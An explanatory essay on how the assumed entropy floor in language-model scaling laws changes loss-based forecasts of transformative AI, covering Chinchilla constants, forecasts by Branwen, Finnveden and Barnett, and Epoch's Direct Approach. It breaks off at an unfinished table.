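# How the assumed entropy floor changes AI timeline forecasts built on a loss target

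## Cross-entropy loss, the entropy floor and scaling laws

Forecasters use "transformative AI" to mean AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Since 2020, some forecasts of its arrival have started from a fairly narrow measurement, the error a language model makes when it predicts text. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each thing that could come next. Engineers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to give a higher probability to the text that actually came next. The error falls so regularly as training uses more compute (arithmetic operations) that researchers have fitted formulas to it. A forecaster can extend such a formula to an error that seems low enough for human-level work, calculate the compute required, and estimate when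 anyone could afford it.

Most of these formulas contain a constant, the entropy floor, which is the loss that would remain at any scale. Nobody knows its exact value. We need a few definitions from information theory to see how much a wrong estimate could matter.

### Tokens, loss and entropy

Language models handle text as tokens, which are often whole short words and otherwise fragments of longer ones. The training set in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) was 96 gigabytes of web text, containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. That is about 4.2 bytes per token, and since a byte of English text is roughly one character, a token averages roughly four characters.

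Researchers score a model on text that was not in its training set. At each position, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The cross-entropy loss is the average penalty per token, and lower is better. Its unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

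Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because writers can continue the same text in different ways. After "she poured herself a cup of", some write "tea" and others "coffee", and a predictor with the exact probability of each still could not tell which comes next. The perfect predictor's average loss is the entropy of the text. A real model's probabilities differ from the true ones, and the extra loss this causes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

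Suppose that in this sentence 80% of writers choose "tea", 20% choose "coffee", and nobody chooses anything else. The entropy is then −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, which is 0.500 nats. A model that gives each word a probability of one half pays ln 2, or 0.693 nats, whichever word comes. Its KL divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.193, and 0.500 + 0.193 is 0.693. The same sum works for any other model of the sentence:

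| Model's probabilities (tea / coffee) | Cross-entropy loss | Entropy of the text | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.026 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.640 | 0.500 | 0.140 |

This identity holds for every pair of distributions, and the KL divergence is never negative. A model that assigns too much probability to "tea" has a higher loss than one that gets the probabilities right, and no model can have a loss below 0.500.

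Going from the first row to the second cuts the loss by 24% but the KL divergence by 87%. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use this point to explain why a tenfold increase in training data barely lowers a large model's loss yet accompanies big changes in what the model can do. Most of the loss is entropy, which more data can't reduce. Mistakes of understanding show up in the KL divergence, which shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase.

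Arora and Goyal give the example of a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A human reader is certain that "they" means the councilmen, so the entropy of that question is zero. A model that gives councilmen and demonstrators equal probability has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, all of it KL divergence. The first row of the table has the same loss but less room for improvement. Arora and Goyal conclude that the model and the text alone are not enough to split a loss into entropy and KL divergence. The split also requires knowing how uncertain people would be, which is easy to find out for one pronoun but very hard for the whole internet.

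### The constant in a scaling law

Forecasters therefore infer the split from the shape of the loss curve as models grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of model size, training data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues fitted one with no floor, in which the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. They saw no departure from this law at the upper end of their range, though they noted that the curve had to flatten before it reached zero.

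Later the same year Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added a constant. With compute *C* as the measure of scale, their formula is

L(C) = E + (C₀ / C)^γ

Here *E* is the entropy floor, also called the irreducible loss. The other term is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. *C₀* is a fitted scale, and the compute exponent γ determines how fast the reducible loss falls.

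Henighan et al. (2020) fitted the formula to models of images, video and mathematics problems. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels (192 tokens), their billion-parameter models came within a few nats per image of the estimated floor. Two separate fits, one against model size and one against compute, put that floor at 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token. The fits agreed less closely elsewhere, giving 3.99 and 4.09 for one way of encoding larger images, and 0.28 and 0.14 for mathematics. Henighan et al. thought a training setting might explain the mathematics discrepancy. They fitted no constant for language, and wrote that even the largest language models did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language.

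Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted the loss as a constant plus two power laws, one in model size and one in training data. This fit is called the "Chinchilla" scaling law, after the model they built with its help. Its constant, 1.69 nats per token, is the entropy floor that most forecasts use.

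That study's floor of 1.69 nats is the loss its fitted curve approaches as model size and data go to infinity. No model reached it, and finite runs constrain it less than one might expect. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5 nats, and we extend its curve first with Kaplan's law, which has no floor, and then with a floor of 1.69 and a compute exponent of one sixth. After ten times the compute, the predictions are 2.23 and 2.24 nats, too close for a noisy experiment to separate. After a million times the compute, they are 1.25 and 1.77. The example is artificial, since the published fits used different text and different tokens, but it shows that two quite different floors can fit much the same data if the exponent is free to adjust. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* argues that assuming a floor of zero biased the exponents in the early fits.

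The fitting procedure matters too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data behind the 2022 fit and found that the published parameters did not match that data, partly because the original optimisation had stopped too early and partly because of rounding.

### Why the floor may not be the entropy

Hoffmann and colleagues write that their constant "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". In one simple case, such a constant is exactly the entropy. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) considers a predictor that counts how often each of V outcomes occurred in D samples and uses the frequencies as its probabilities. Its expected loss is the entropy plus (V − 1)/(2D), plus smaller terms. For the tea and coffee sentence, V is 2, so the excess is about 0.005 nats after 100 samples and 0.0005 after 1,000. As D grows, the loss approaches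 the entropy, because a table of frequencies can represent any distribution and more samples bring it closer to the true one.

For language models, equating the constant with the entropy of the data is an assumption. Henighan and colleagues state that it requires a transformer (the network design behind nearly all of these models) to be able to reproduce the data distribution exactly, given unlimited data and then unlimited size and compute. If it cannot, the constant also includes some KL divergence that scaling can never remove. Liu therefore says the floor contains "at least" the mean entropy of the next token.

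The entropy floor also depends on how much text the predictor sees. Hoffmann and colleagues define their floor as the lowest possible loss for a predictor that sees a past of limited length. If a novel's opening chapter would help predict a word in its last, but no longer fits in the input, the uncertainty it would have removed counts as irreducible. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines the floor as the entropy of the output given the input. It therefore includes uncertainty due to relevant information missing from the input, and for any one task, supplying more context, such as a retrieved document, lowers it. He also notes that computer code has positive entropy as a string of tokens even where the specification settles what it must do, because programmers choose their own variable names. Part of the floor is therefore uncertainty that doesn't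 affect the quality of the work.

An asymptote can also be the limit of a particular training recipe. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues hold the amount of text fixed and let model size grow. They improve the recipe, mainly with a much stronger penalty on large parameters, and take the asymptote of the resulting power law as the best loss the recipe could reach. That limit includes whatever the models fail to learn from a finite amount of text, so it doesn't measure how unpredictable the text is.

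Shortcomings of the architecture, the context or the data can only put the fitted floor above the entropy that an ideal predictor with access to the whole past would face. Extrapolation error can put it above or below. A forecaster who treats reducible loss as KL divergence is assuming that the fitted floor equals the entropy. If the fitted floor is 1.69 and the entropy is really 1.60, a model with a loss of 1.79 has a reducible loss of 0.10 but a KL divergence of 0.19. From here on, "entropy floor" means the fitted constant, and "entropy of the text" means the property of the writing itself.

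### Nats per token and bits per character

Machine-learning papers mostly give loss in nats per token, while the older literature on the entropy of English uses bits per character. A loss of 1.69 nats per token is 2.44 bits per token, or about 0.6 bits per character assuming four characters per token. A difference of 0.1 nats per token is about 0.036 bits per character, which is small next to the published estimates for English, which differ by more than a factor of two.

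Four characters per token is only an average, and per-token figures for the same text vary with the tokenizer (the procedure that cuts text into tokens). Arora and Goyal point out that even the constant in the scaling law depends on the tokenizer.

The floor also depends on the mixture of text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model, on several kinds of writing and reported bits per byte, which for English is nearly the same as bits per character. Chinchilla scored 0.67 on general web pages, 0.87 on film subtitles, 1.11 on mathematics problems and 0.34 on code. The code score can be far below the converted floor of 0.6 because that floor is an average over a training mixture that was mostly web pages and books and only about 4% code. The 1.69 figure is therefore the floor for one blend of text, and a forecast about scientific papers or software would strictly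 need a different one.

### From a loss to a date

Forecasters choose a loss target, use a scaling law to calculate the training compute needed to reach it, and then use trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithms to estimate the year in which someone could carry out a training run of that size. The target has to be above the floor, *E*, because the loss only approaches *E* and would take infinite compute to reach it (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023, *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*).

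A target a little above the floor is possible, but it makes the compute figure touchy. Solved for compute, the formula with the constant becomes

C = C₀ / (L − E)^(1/γ)

so what counts is the distance between the target and the floor, raised to a high power. Liu derives a compute exponent of about one sixth from theory, which makes it the sixth power, and halving the distance then multiplies the compute by 64. Take a target of 1 nat above the floor, keep the target and the other constants as they are, and raise the floor by 0.05 nat. The required compute goes up by a factor of about 1.4. If the target was only 0.1 nat above the floor, the same 0.05 halves the distance and the factor is 64, for a change of less than 0.02 bits per character.

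## 2020–2021: extrapolating loss to a human level

The first loss-target forecasts were not sensitive to the assumed entropy floor because the 2020 scaling law for language had none. Under that law, which Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020, any target above zero needs only a finite amount of compute. The researchers did not know the minimum loss, but supposed it was much lower than any loss their models had reached.

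### A guess at the floor

Kaplan and colleagues guessed where the trend might stop. In their fits, a developer who spends a growing budget efficiently puts most of it into larger models, and the amount of training text grows only about 1.8-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. When text is the limit, the loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.03, more slowly than the power of −0.05 in the compute law. With enough compute, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than that amount of text could support. The two curves cross at about 10,000 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 arithmetic operations), with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in the text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the text's entropy.

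That is very close to the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted two years later, but the match was probably partly luck. Kaplan and colleagues warned that small changes in the exponents could change their numbers by a factor of ten in either direction, and the two groups used different text.

GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in May 2020, took about 3,640 petaflop-days to train, so the conjecture implied that the trend would end at less than three times that amount of compute. Yet *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, extended the power law by two more orders of magnitude and found "only a slight (if any) departure" from it.

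Later that year, Henighan and colleagues published fits with a constant term for domains other than language. Their mathematics results are a reason for caution about reading such a constant as an entropy. They note that a mathematics problem determines its answer, so the entropy of the answers should be zero. Yet both of their fits gave a floor well above zero on a test set harder than the training problems.

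Henighan and colleagues also found that larger image models can keep improving when their loss is near the floor. They retrained models that predict 32 by 32 pixel images to classify pictures. Beyond about 10 million parameters, the prediction loss was flattening out towards its floor, but the classification error kept falling as a power law. They concluded that a good deal of the meaning lies in the last few bits of loss above the floor. Kaplan and colleagues had made a similar point with a thought experiment in which adding random tokens to every text raises the loss by a constant, though the model is no less capable. The distance above that constant is the better measure of performance.

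### Branwen's 2.2 million

In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen used the floorless law to make a forecast, during an online discussion of what loss counts as human level on text prediction. He started from the curve for GPT-3's training runs, which puts the loss at 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is compute in petaflop-days. For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop-days, the predicted loss is 1.73 nats.

Branwen then needed a human score to aim at, and the only benchmark he could find with figures for people, GPT-2 and GPT-3 was LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. It is scored by perplexity, the exponential of the loss in nats. A perplexity of 3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely words. GPT-3 scored 3.0 with no worked examples in its input and 1.92 with a few. OpenAI had put people at 1 to 2 without giving a source, and Branwen guessed that they were closer to 1.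 He judged that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a human, which he thought, if anything, understated the gap, and set the target at half of GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats, or 0.86.

The arithmetic is correct. Raising 2.2 million to the power −0.048 gives 0.496, and 1.73 × 0.496 is 0.86, so the target needs about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. The assumption that the loss must halve is less certain. If "twice the error" is a ratio of perplexities, closing the gap means subtracting ln 2 from the loss, which makes the target 1.04 nats. That needs about 43,000 times GPT-3's compute, roughly a fiftieth as much.

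Branwen derived two dates from the 2.2-million-fold increase in compute over GPT-3. The compute of the largest AI projects had been doubling every 3.4 months, and at that pace 22 doublings take a little over six years, which gave 2027, a date he called a little unlikely. For the second date, he used Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance halves every 16 months. If GPT-3 cost about $5 million, the human-level model would have cost roughly $10 trillion in 2020, and about $1 billion after 14 halvings, in 2038.

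All of this assumes a floor of zero. To find out how much the assumption matters, we can keep GPT-3's loss at 1.73, keep the speed at which the loss was falling there, keep the target at 0.86, and change only the floor:

| Entropy floor (nats per token) | Compute needed, as a multiple of GPT-3's | Date if the largest runs double every 3.4 months | Date if the cost halves every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
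| 0 | 2.2 million | 2027 | 2038 |
| 0.5 | about 80 million | 2028 | 2045 |
| 0.7 | about 11 billion | 2030 | 2054 |
| 0.86 or more | no finite amount | never | never |

The floor of 1.7 that Kaplan and colleagues had conjectured falls well within the last row. If that floor were correct, no human or machine could score 0.86 on that text. The target would then be wrong, but human-level AI would not be ruled out.

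### Why the early data did not settle it

Branwen had no good way to tell which row applied. On a plot with logarithmic axes the floorless law is a straight line, and its slope is the exponent, 0.048. A curve with a floor has a slope that changes along the way: at any point it equals the compute exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. The fit that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which has a compute exponent of about 0.15 when size and data are in balance, gives these values:

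| Training compute (operations) | Loss with a floor of 1.69 | Reducible part | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.54 | 1.85 | 0.080 |
| 10^20 | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.054 |
| 10^21 | 2.33 | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| 3 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 1.95 | 0.26 | 0.021 |

Between 10^20 and 10^21 operations, the curve with a floor of 1.69 has an average slope of 0.048, the same as the curve with no floor, so the two run parallel there. The largest runs of Kaplan and colleagues were in this region, at about 1.2 × 10^21 operations (1.5 billion parameters × 250,000 steps × about half a million tokens per step × six operations per parameter per token).

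The match is only local, though. By GPT-3's compute, the curve with the floor is almost 0.2 nats above the extended straight line, a gap that should be visible. But the GPT-3 results didn't settle whether the floor existed. The runs used a different mixture of text, so their losses can't be compared directly with the 2022 curve. A bend in the line could also have another cause. Henighan and colleagues cautioned that the largest language models had not trained to convergence, so deviations from the trend were not necessarily meaningful. DeepMind met the same ambiguity a year later with Gopher. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the losses follow a straight line from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but Gopher is noticeably off it. DeepMind's researchers could not say whether Gopher was under-trained or the power law was ending. The line still held on one collection of books but failed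 badly on a set of summaries.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between regimes. According to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), later work mostly adds a constant because it improves the fit. But a line with no floor still works well enough over a short range, and *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses one for its own compute-optimal runs.

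### Finnveden: benchmarks in place of a human loss

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, written late in 2020, did not need a human-level loss, because it used loss only to link compute to test scores. Finnveden took the eight models in the GPT-3 paper, sorted their benchmark results into 11 categories, and rescaled each category so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best achievable score. He plotted these scores against the logarithm of the prediction loss rather than model size, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than is efficient for the small ones. He then extended the trends with straight lines and S-shaped curves, and used one of Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws without an entropy floor to work out the compute needed to reach each loss.

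He concluded that near-optimal scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that five or six orders of magnitude would be enough, at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He lowered that cost roughly tenfold to account for better algorithms, partly offset by bottlenecks such as data, and expected cheaper hardware to reduce it to between $1 billion and $10 billion over the next five to ten years. He expected such a model to handle tasks like customer service and routine assistant work, but did not expect it to automate most of the economy.

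Finnveden recognized that the loss could not fall below some non-zero value. He argued that benchmark scores would probably keep improving with compute much as before even if the loss curve began to bend, because the steady relationship is between reducible loss and the reducible part of the benchmark error. If he is right, the assumed floor has little effect on his estimate. The logarithm of reducible loss falls in a straight line against the logarithm of compute whatever the floor is, so a benchmark trend that is straight when plotted against log reducible loss is also straight against log compute.

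This method depends entirely on the shape of the benchmark trends, and Finnveden acknowledged that the important predictions were shaky. Even choosing between two sets of constants from the same paper by Kaplan and colleagues changed his compute figures by a factor of two to five. It is also unclear what a perfect score would mean, since none of the tests required long-term planning or new scientific ideas.

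### Barnett: a straight line through time

In 2021 Matthew Barnett, who later worked on loss targets with Besiroglu, extrapolated language-modelling records over time without using compute. From a public database, he took benchmarks with at least five record-setting papers and at least one record from 2020 or later. For each benchmark he drew a straight line through the record entropies over time and found when it would reach an estimate of the entropy of English. His main threshold was 0.6 bits per character, the lower end of the range Claude Shannon estimated around 1950 by having people guess the next letter. He also tried 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8.

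With a threshold of 0.6 and one data point per record, the median date across benchmarks was June 2022 and the mean was December 2024. Individual dates ranged from less than a year away to 2034 for one character-level benchmark. Changing the threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 moved the result by a few years at most. Barnett acknowledged that he had not estimated the entropy of each dataset, that the database relied on user submissions, and that some records came from models with extra training data. He still expected a better analysis to land within 20 years of his mean.

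That is surprisingly little, given that 0.4 to 0.8 bits per character is 1.1 to 2.2 nats per token at four characters per token, a range far wider than the few tenths of a nat that undermined Branwen's target. The reason is that the extrapolation is a straight line, which doesn't flatten toward a floor. Suppose the record is 1.0 bits per character and falls by a constant 0.1 a year. The line reaches 0.8 in two years, 0.6 in four and 0.4 in six.

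With a floor at 0.5, a record that starts falling at the same speed closes about 18% of its remaining distance to the floor each year. (A compute exponent of one sixth gives this rate if training compute grows 3.3-fold a year.) The curve reaches 0.8 after 2.6 years, which is hardly different from Barnett's line, but it takes eight years to reach 0.6 and never reaches 0.5 or 0.4. Barnett's low sensitivity therefore comes from the line he chose, and is little evidence of how much the entropy of English matters.

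A higher assumed entropy brings Barnett's date forward, whereas it pushed back the date for Branwen, who held the target at 0.86. Barnett's threshold is itself an estimate of the entropy, so a higher estimate makes the target easier to reach. Only a trend that ignores the floor can give a finite date for reaching it. Barnett knew that matching the entropy of the text was a superhuman standard, but thought the records were approaching it at a roughly linear rate.

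### Had GPT-3 already passed people?

Both forecasts used the phrase "human-level", and in 2020 people disagreed about whether GPT-3 was above or below it. Steve Omohundro had presented perplexities of 35.8 for GPT-2, 20.5 for GPT-3 and 12 for humans, which put humans well ahead. But the scores came from different datasets, the Penn Treebank for the models and the One Billion Word benchmark for humans. A participant in the discussion with Branwen converted GPT-3's 1.73 nats into about 0.62 bits per character, compared that with a published range of 0.65 to 1.10 for human predictors, and concluded that GPT-3 was probably already superhuman.

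The person who had started the discussion suspected that predicting internet text as well as a human would require human-level intelligence. If GPT-3 already predicted text that well while still failing at common-sense reasoning, that idea was false, and reaching human-level loss could not serve as a sign of transformative AI.

In *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck, Fabien and Lawrence tried to settle the matter by experiment. They first rejected the figure of 12, which Shen and colleagues had obtained in 2017 by asking people to rate how human a sentence looked, fitting a cubic curve to the ratings of some weak models, and extending the curve far beyond the data.

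Sixty people then guessed the next token of random web documents and saw the true token after each guess. They were staff and advisers of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and members of an online group paid $30 an hour. Across 18,530 guesses they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 49% of the time on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant except one, who had guessed only 70 tokens. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%, so practice didn't seem to help much.

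Loss is harder to measure in people than accuracy, because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. So in a further experiment Buck and colleagues showed people the true next token beside another likely one, asked for the relative odds, and estimated a human perplexity from 1,640 such comparisons. By this estimate, people did worse than a two-layer toy model. This is much weaker evidence than the accuracy result, because it assumes that all humans have the same probabilities in mind, players could choose from only 11 ratios, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Buck and colleagues accept that part of the high human perplexity comes from bad calibration rather than bad prediction.

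Several readers objected that the players were novices. One argued that the brain constantly predicts language, but that a strange computer game can't measure this ability, just as attaching GPT-3 to an untrained robot body couldn't measure GPT-3's. Months of practice might bring the ability out. This is possible, but the forecasts need a number for human-level loss, and an ability nobody has measured doesn't provide one.

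Buck and colleagues prefer the explanation that much of next-token prediction is guessing sentence structure and word choice. A model has to learn every feature that affects the next token, while a person writing a coherent paragraph only has to continue it in one reasonable way. The smallest version of GPT-2 predicted tokens better than people did but wrote far worse. On this evidence, human loss is a poor target for a timeline, because weak models had passed it before any of these forecasts were made and no transformation followed.

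In the comments, Barnett proposed a different standard: the perplexity at which a judge can no longer reliably tell a long stretch of generated text from a real one. He argued that a model that met this standard could stand in for a human writer, even if humans predict tokens poorly. Buck and colleagues replied that this resembled what Shen and colleagues had tried in 2017, and that it measured the quality of writing rather than performance on the models' training task. Writing quality is more relevant to a forecast of economic change than performance on the training task.

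## 2022–2023: the Chinchilla scaling law and Epoch's Direct Approach

In February 2023, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu turned Barnett's idea of a judge into a forecasting method called the Direct Approach. They developed it at Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They asked how much compute a developer would need before an expert could no longer tell a model's writing from a human's, rather than when a model would predict text as well as a person. Their answer depends on the details of the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law.

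### The five constants

Hoffmann and colleagues write the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, as

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The fitted values in the Chinchilla scaling law are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, where E is the entropy floor. The size term, A / N^α, is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, N, and the data term, B / D^β, is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens, D. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.083 nats and the data term is 0.163. The formula therefore gives a loss of about 1.94 nats, of which only 0.25 is reducible.

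Theory for simpler networks and training methods suggests that the exponents on N and D should both be one half, but the fitted exponents are well below that.

The evidence for the floor is weaker than the evidence for the rest of the study. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how a developer should divide compute between model size and data. Two of them look for the model size with the lowest loss at each level of compute and don't involve a floor. Only the third, which fits the formula above, produces a value for *E*. All three gave similar advice, which DeepMind tested by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every benchmark. That is good evidence for the advice but little evidence for the floor, because a constant that doesn't depend on N or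 D doesn't affect the best way to divide compute between them.

### The best split of a compute budget

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C = 6ND. With compute fixed, 1% more parameters means 1% less text. The size term then falls by α percent of itself and the data term rises by β percent of itself. The best split is the point where the two changes cancel:

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

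Combining this with C = 6ND gives the best size and the best amount of text for any budget:

N = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β))

The published constants give G = 1.34 and exponents of 0.45 for parameters and 0.55 for text, the same values as in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times and 1.8 times. For Gopher's 5.76 × 10^23 operations, the constants give a best size of 32 billion parameters, though Hoffmann and colleagues report 40 billion from the same fit. They print the exponents to only two decimals, which is probably enough to explain the difference.

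The condition for the best split also fixes the ratio between the two terms. The data term is always α/β, or 1.21, times the size term, so both shrink at the same rate as compute grows and their sum is a single power law:

L − E = K · C^(−γ)

γ = αβ/(α+β)

K = A · G^(−α) · (1 + α/β) · 6^γ

The published constants give γ = 0.154 and K = 1,071. *C₀* in the general formula with a floor is then about 5.4 × 10^19 operations, the compute at which the reducible loss would be 1 nat.

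Since 1/γ is about 6.5, halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times the compute, and cutting it tenfold takes 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. With Chinchilla's compute, about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, the best split between parameters and training data gives a reducible loss of 0.24 nats. Reaching 0.024 nats would take 1.9 × 10^30 operations. If both exponents in the scaling law had been one half, as the theory suggests, γ would be 0.25 and the same tenfold cut would take only four orders of magnitude more compute.

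### Indistinguishability in place of the floor

Barnett's 2021 forecast used the entropy of English as its target loss, which no finite amount of compute reaches under the Chinchilla law. He concluded that human-level loss must be slightly above this entropy, and the Direct Approach is a way to estimate the gap.

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that if a judge with good tools and plenty of time cannot tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert. They reason that any defect would help the judge tell the two apart. Turing's imitation game relies on the same intuition.

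They chose scientific research as the task because cheap automated research would probably speed up economic growth a great deal. Barnett simplified research to writing papers, reasoning that a process that reliably produces good, honest papers must also be getting the hypotheses, experiments and data right. He accepted that science also requires observing the world, and that a good reasoner might not transform the economy straight away.

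Epoch's Direct Approach measures how hard a model is to tell apart from an expert by its k-performance, the average number of samples a judge needs to reliably distinguish the two. A sample is one token in language and one move in the chess example. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, and nearly all games end sooner, the program must play at about grandmaster level or better.

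### How many tokens an ideal judge needs

Barnett and Besiroglu start with an ideal judge who knows the exact probabilities that the human and the model would each give to every token. The judge uses a sequential test, a method the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1945. The judge reads one token at a time and stops after reaching a chosen level of confidence.

The judge keeps a running total, which starts at zero because the human and the model are equally likely to be the author. Each token adds the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the human to its probability under the model, so the total rises when the human is more likely to write the token and falls when the model is. For 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, the judge stops when the total reaches ln 9 (about 2.197) or −ln 9.

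If the text is human, the total rises on average by the KL divergence at each token, because that is what KL divergence measures. The judge ends at the right threshold 90% of the time and at the wrong one 10% of the time, so the average total at the end is (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.197, or 1.758. Dividing by the average step gives the average number of tokens. For any confidence level p,

tokens = (2p − 1) · ln(p / (1 − p)) / KL

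In the tea and coffee example, for the model that gives "tea" 70% and "coffee" 30%, each "tea" adds 0.134 to the total and each "coffee" subtracts 0.405. The average change per sentence of human text is 0.8 × 0.134 − 0.2 × 0.405 = 0.026, which is the KL divergence. An ideal judge would need about 68 sentences to tell the model's text from human text.

Barnett and Besiroglu's longer expression reduces to the same formula when the text is human. Their version for text written by the model has a stray minus sign that makes the number of tokens negative, though the intended meaning is clear. The definition of k-performance also differs slightly from what the scaling law predicts, because k-performance counts tokens written by the model, while loss is measured on human text. In the tea example, the average step is 0.028 on the model's own text and 0.026 on human text. The two numbers stay close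 as long as the model's probabilities are close to the human ones everywhere, so using one for the other usually causes little error.

The formula also assumes that the judge stops almost exactly at the threshold. Nuño Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, pointed out that this fails if a model is nearly perfect but has occasional obvious tells, like the malformed hands in some AI images. Suppose a model is perfect except that once in every 1,000 tokens it writes something no human would. Its KL divergence is 0.001, so the formula gives about 1,760 tokens. An ideal judge reading the model would stop after about 890 on average, because the first tell shows that the writer isn't human, and a judge reading a human would need about 2,200. Sempere did not expect this assumption to cause much error. In this example, the formula's token estimate is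 off by a factor of about two, which under the scaling law becomes a factor of almost 100 in compute, still small next to the other uncertainties in this forecast.

The simple test also requires independent samples, but each word in a text depends on the words before it. To handle this, Barnett and Besiroglu treat language as a stationary ergodic process, which means that its statistics don't change over time and that one long enough sample represents the whole. For long texts, the judge's total then grows at the rate of the KL divergence per token, as before. They acknowledge that real language isn't like this, because a word can depend on something arbitrarily far back. Sempere thought the approximation reasonable, but wondered if it would hold for texts that contain new scientific discoveries, which are the texts that matter most here.

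### The human slowdown factor

No real judge knows the exact probabilities of every token. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge learns from each token in the same direction as the ideal one, but more slowly by a constant factor. If the slowdown factor is 10, each token moves the human's total by a tenth as much, and the human needs ten times as many tokens. They show that a judge who notices only one clue in ten would on average behave the same way. So

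k-performance = slowdown × 1.758 / KL

at 90% confidence. In compute terms, a higher slowdown factor is good news for the developer, since a judge who is easier to fool allows a larger distance above the floor.

Nobody had measured the slowdown factor. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which trained volunteers uncover a text word by word, say when they are 90% sure whether a human wrote it, and earn rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. Comparing their results with the ideal judge's would give the slowdown factor and show whether it is the same for different models, as the method assumes. In the meantime, Barnett and Besiroglu averaged guesses from Epoch's staff.

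Sempere found the constant slowdown irritating because judges who knew they updated ten times too slowly could correct for it. He suspected that people also misread some evidence that points to the model as pointing to the human. Such errors could cancel out part of the evidence and slow the judge down even more. The slowdown would then depend on what kinds of mistakes the model makes, so a single constant would be a rough average at best.

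### From 21,000 tokens to 10^35 operations

Epoch's staff guessed that a transformative model would need a k-performance between 3,129 and 141,714 tokens (the 15th and 85th percentiles), with a median of about 21,000. For the slowdown they gave 9.85 to 289, with a median of about 53. The calculation for the two medians, at 90% confidence, goes as follows:

1. A human judge who needs 21,000 tokens, and is 53 times slower than ideal, corresponds to an ideal judge who needs 21,000 / 53, or about 396 tokens.
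2. The KL divergence must be 1.758 / 396, or 0.0044 nats per token.
3. If the KL divergence equals the reducible loss, the compute is 5.4 × 10^19 / 0.0044^6.5, which is about 10^35 operations.

The target is a loss of 1.6944 nats, just above the assumed entropy floor of 1.69. Reaching it would take more than eleven orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. With that computation split optimally between model size and training data, the model would have about 4 × 10^15 parameters and train on about 5 × 10^18 tokens, more than three million times as many as Chinchilla.

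The figure is very sensitive to both guesses, because each enters through the power of 6.5:

| k-performance required | Slowdown 9.85 | Slowdown 53 | Slowdown 289 |
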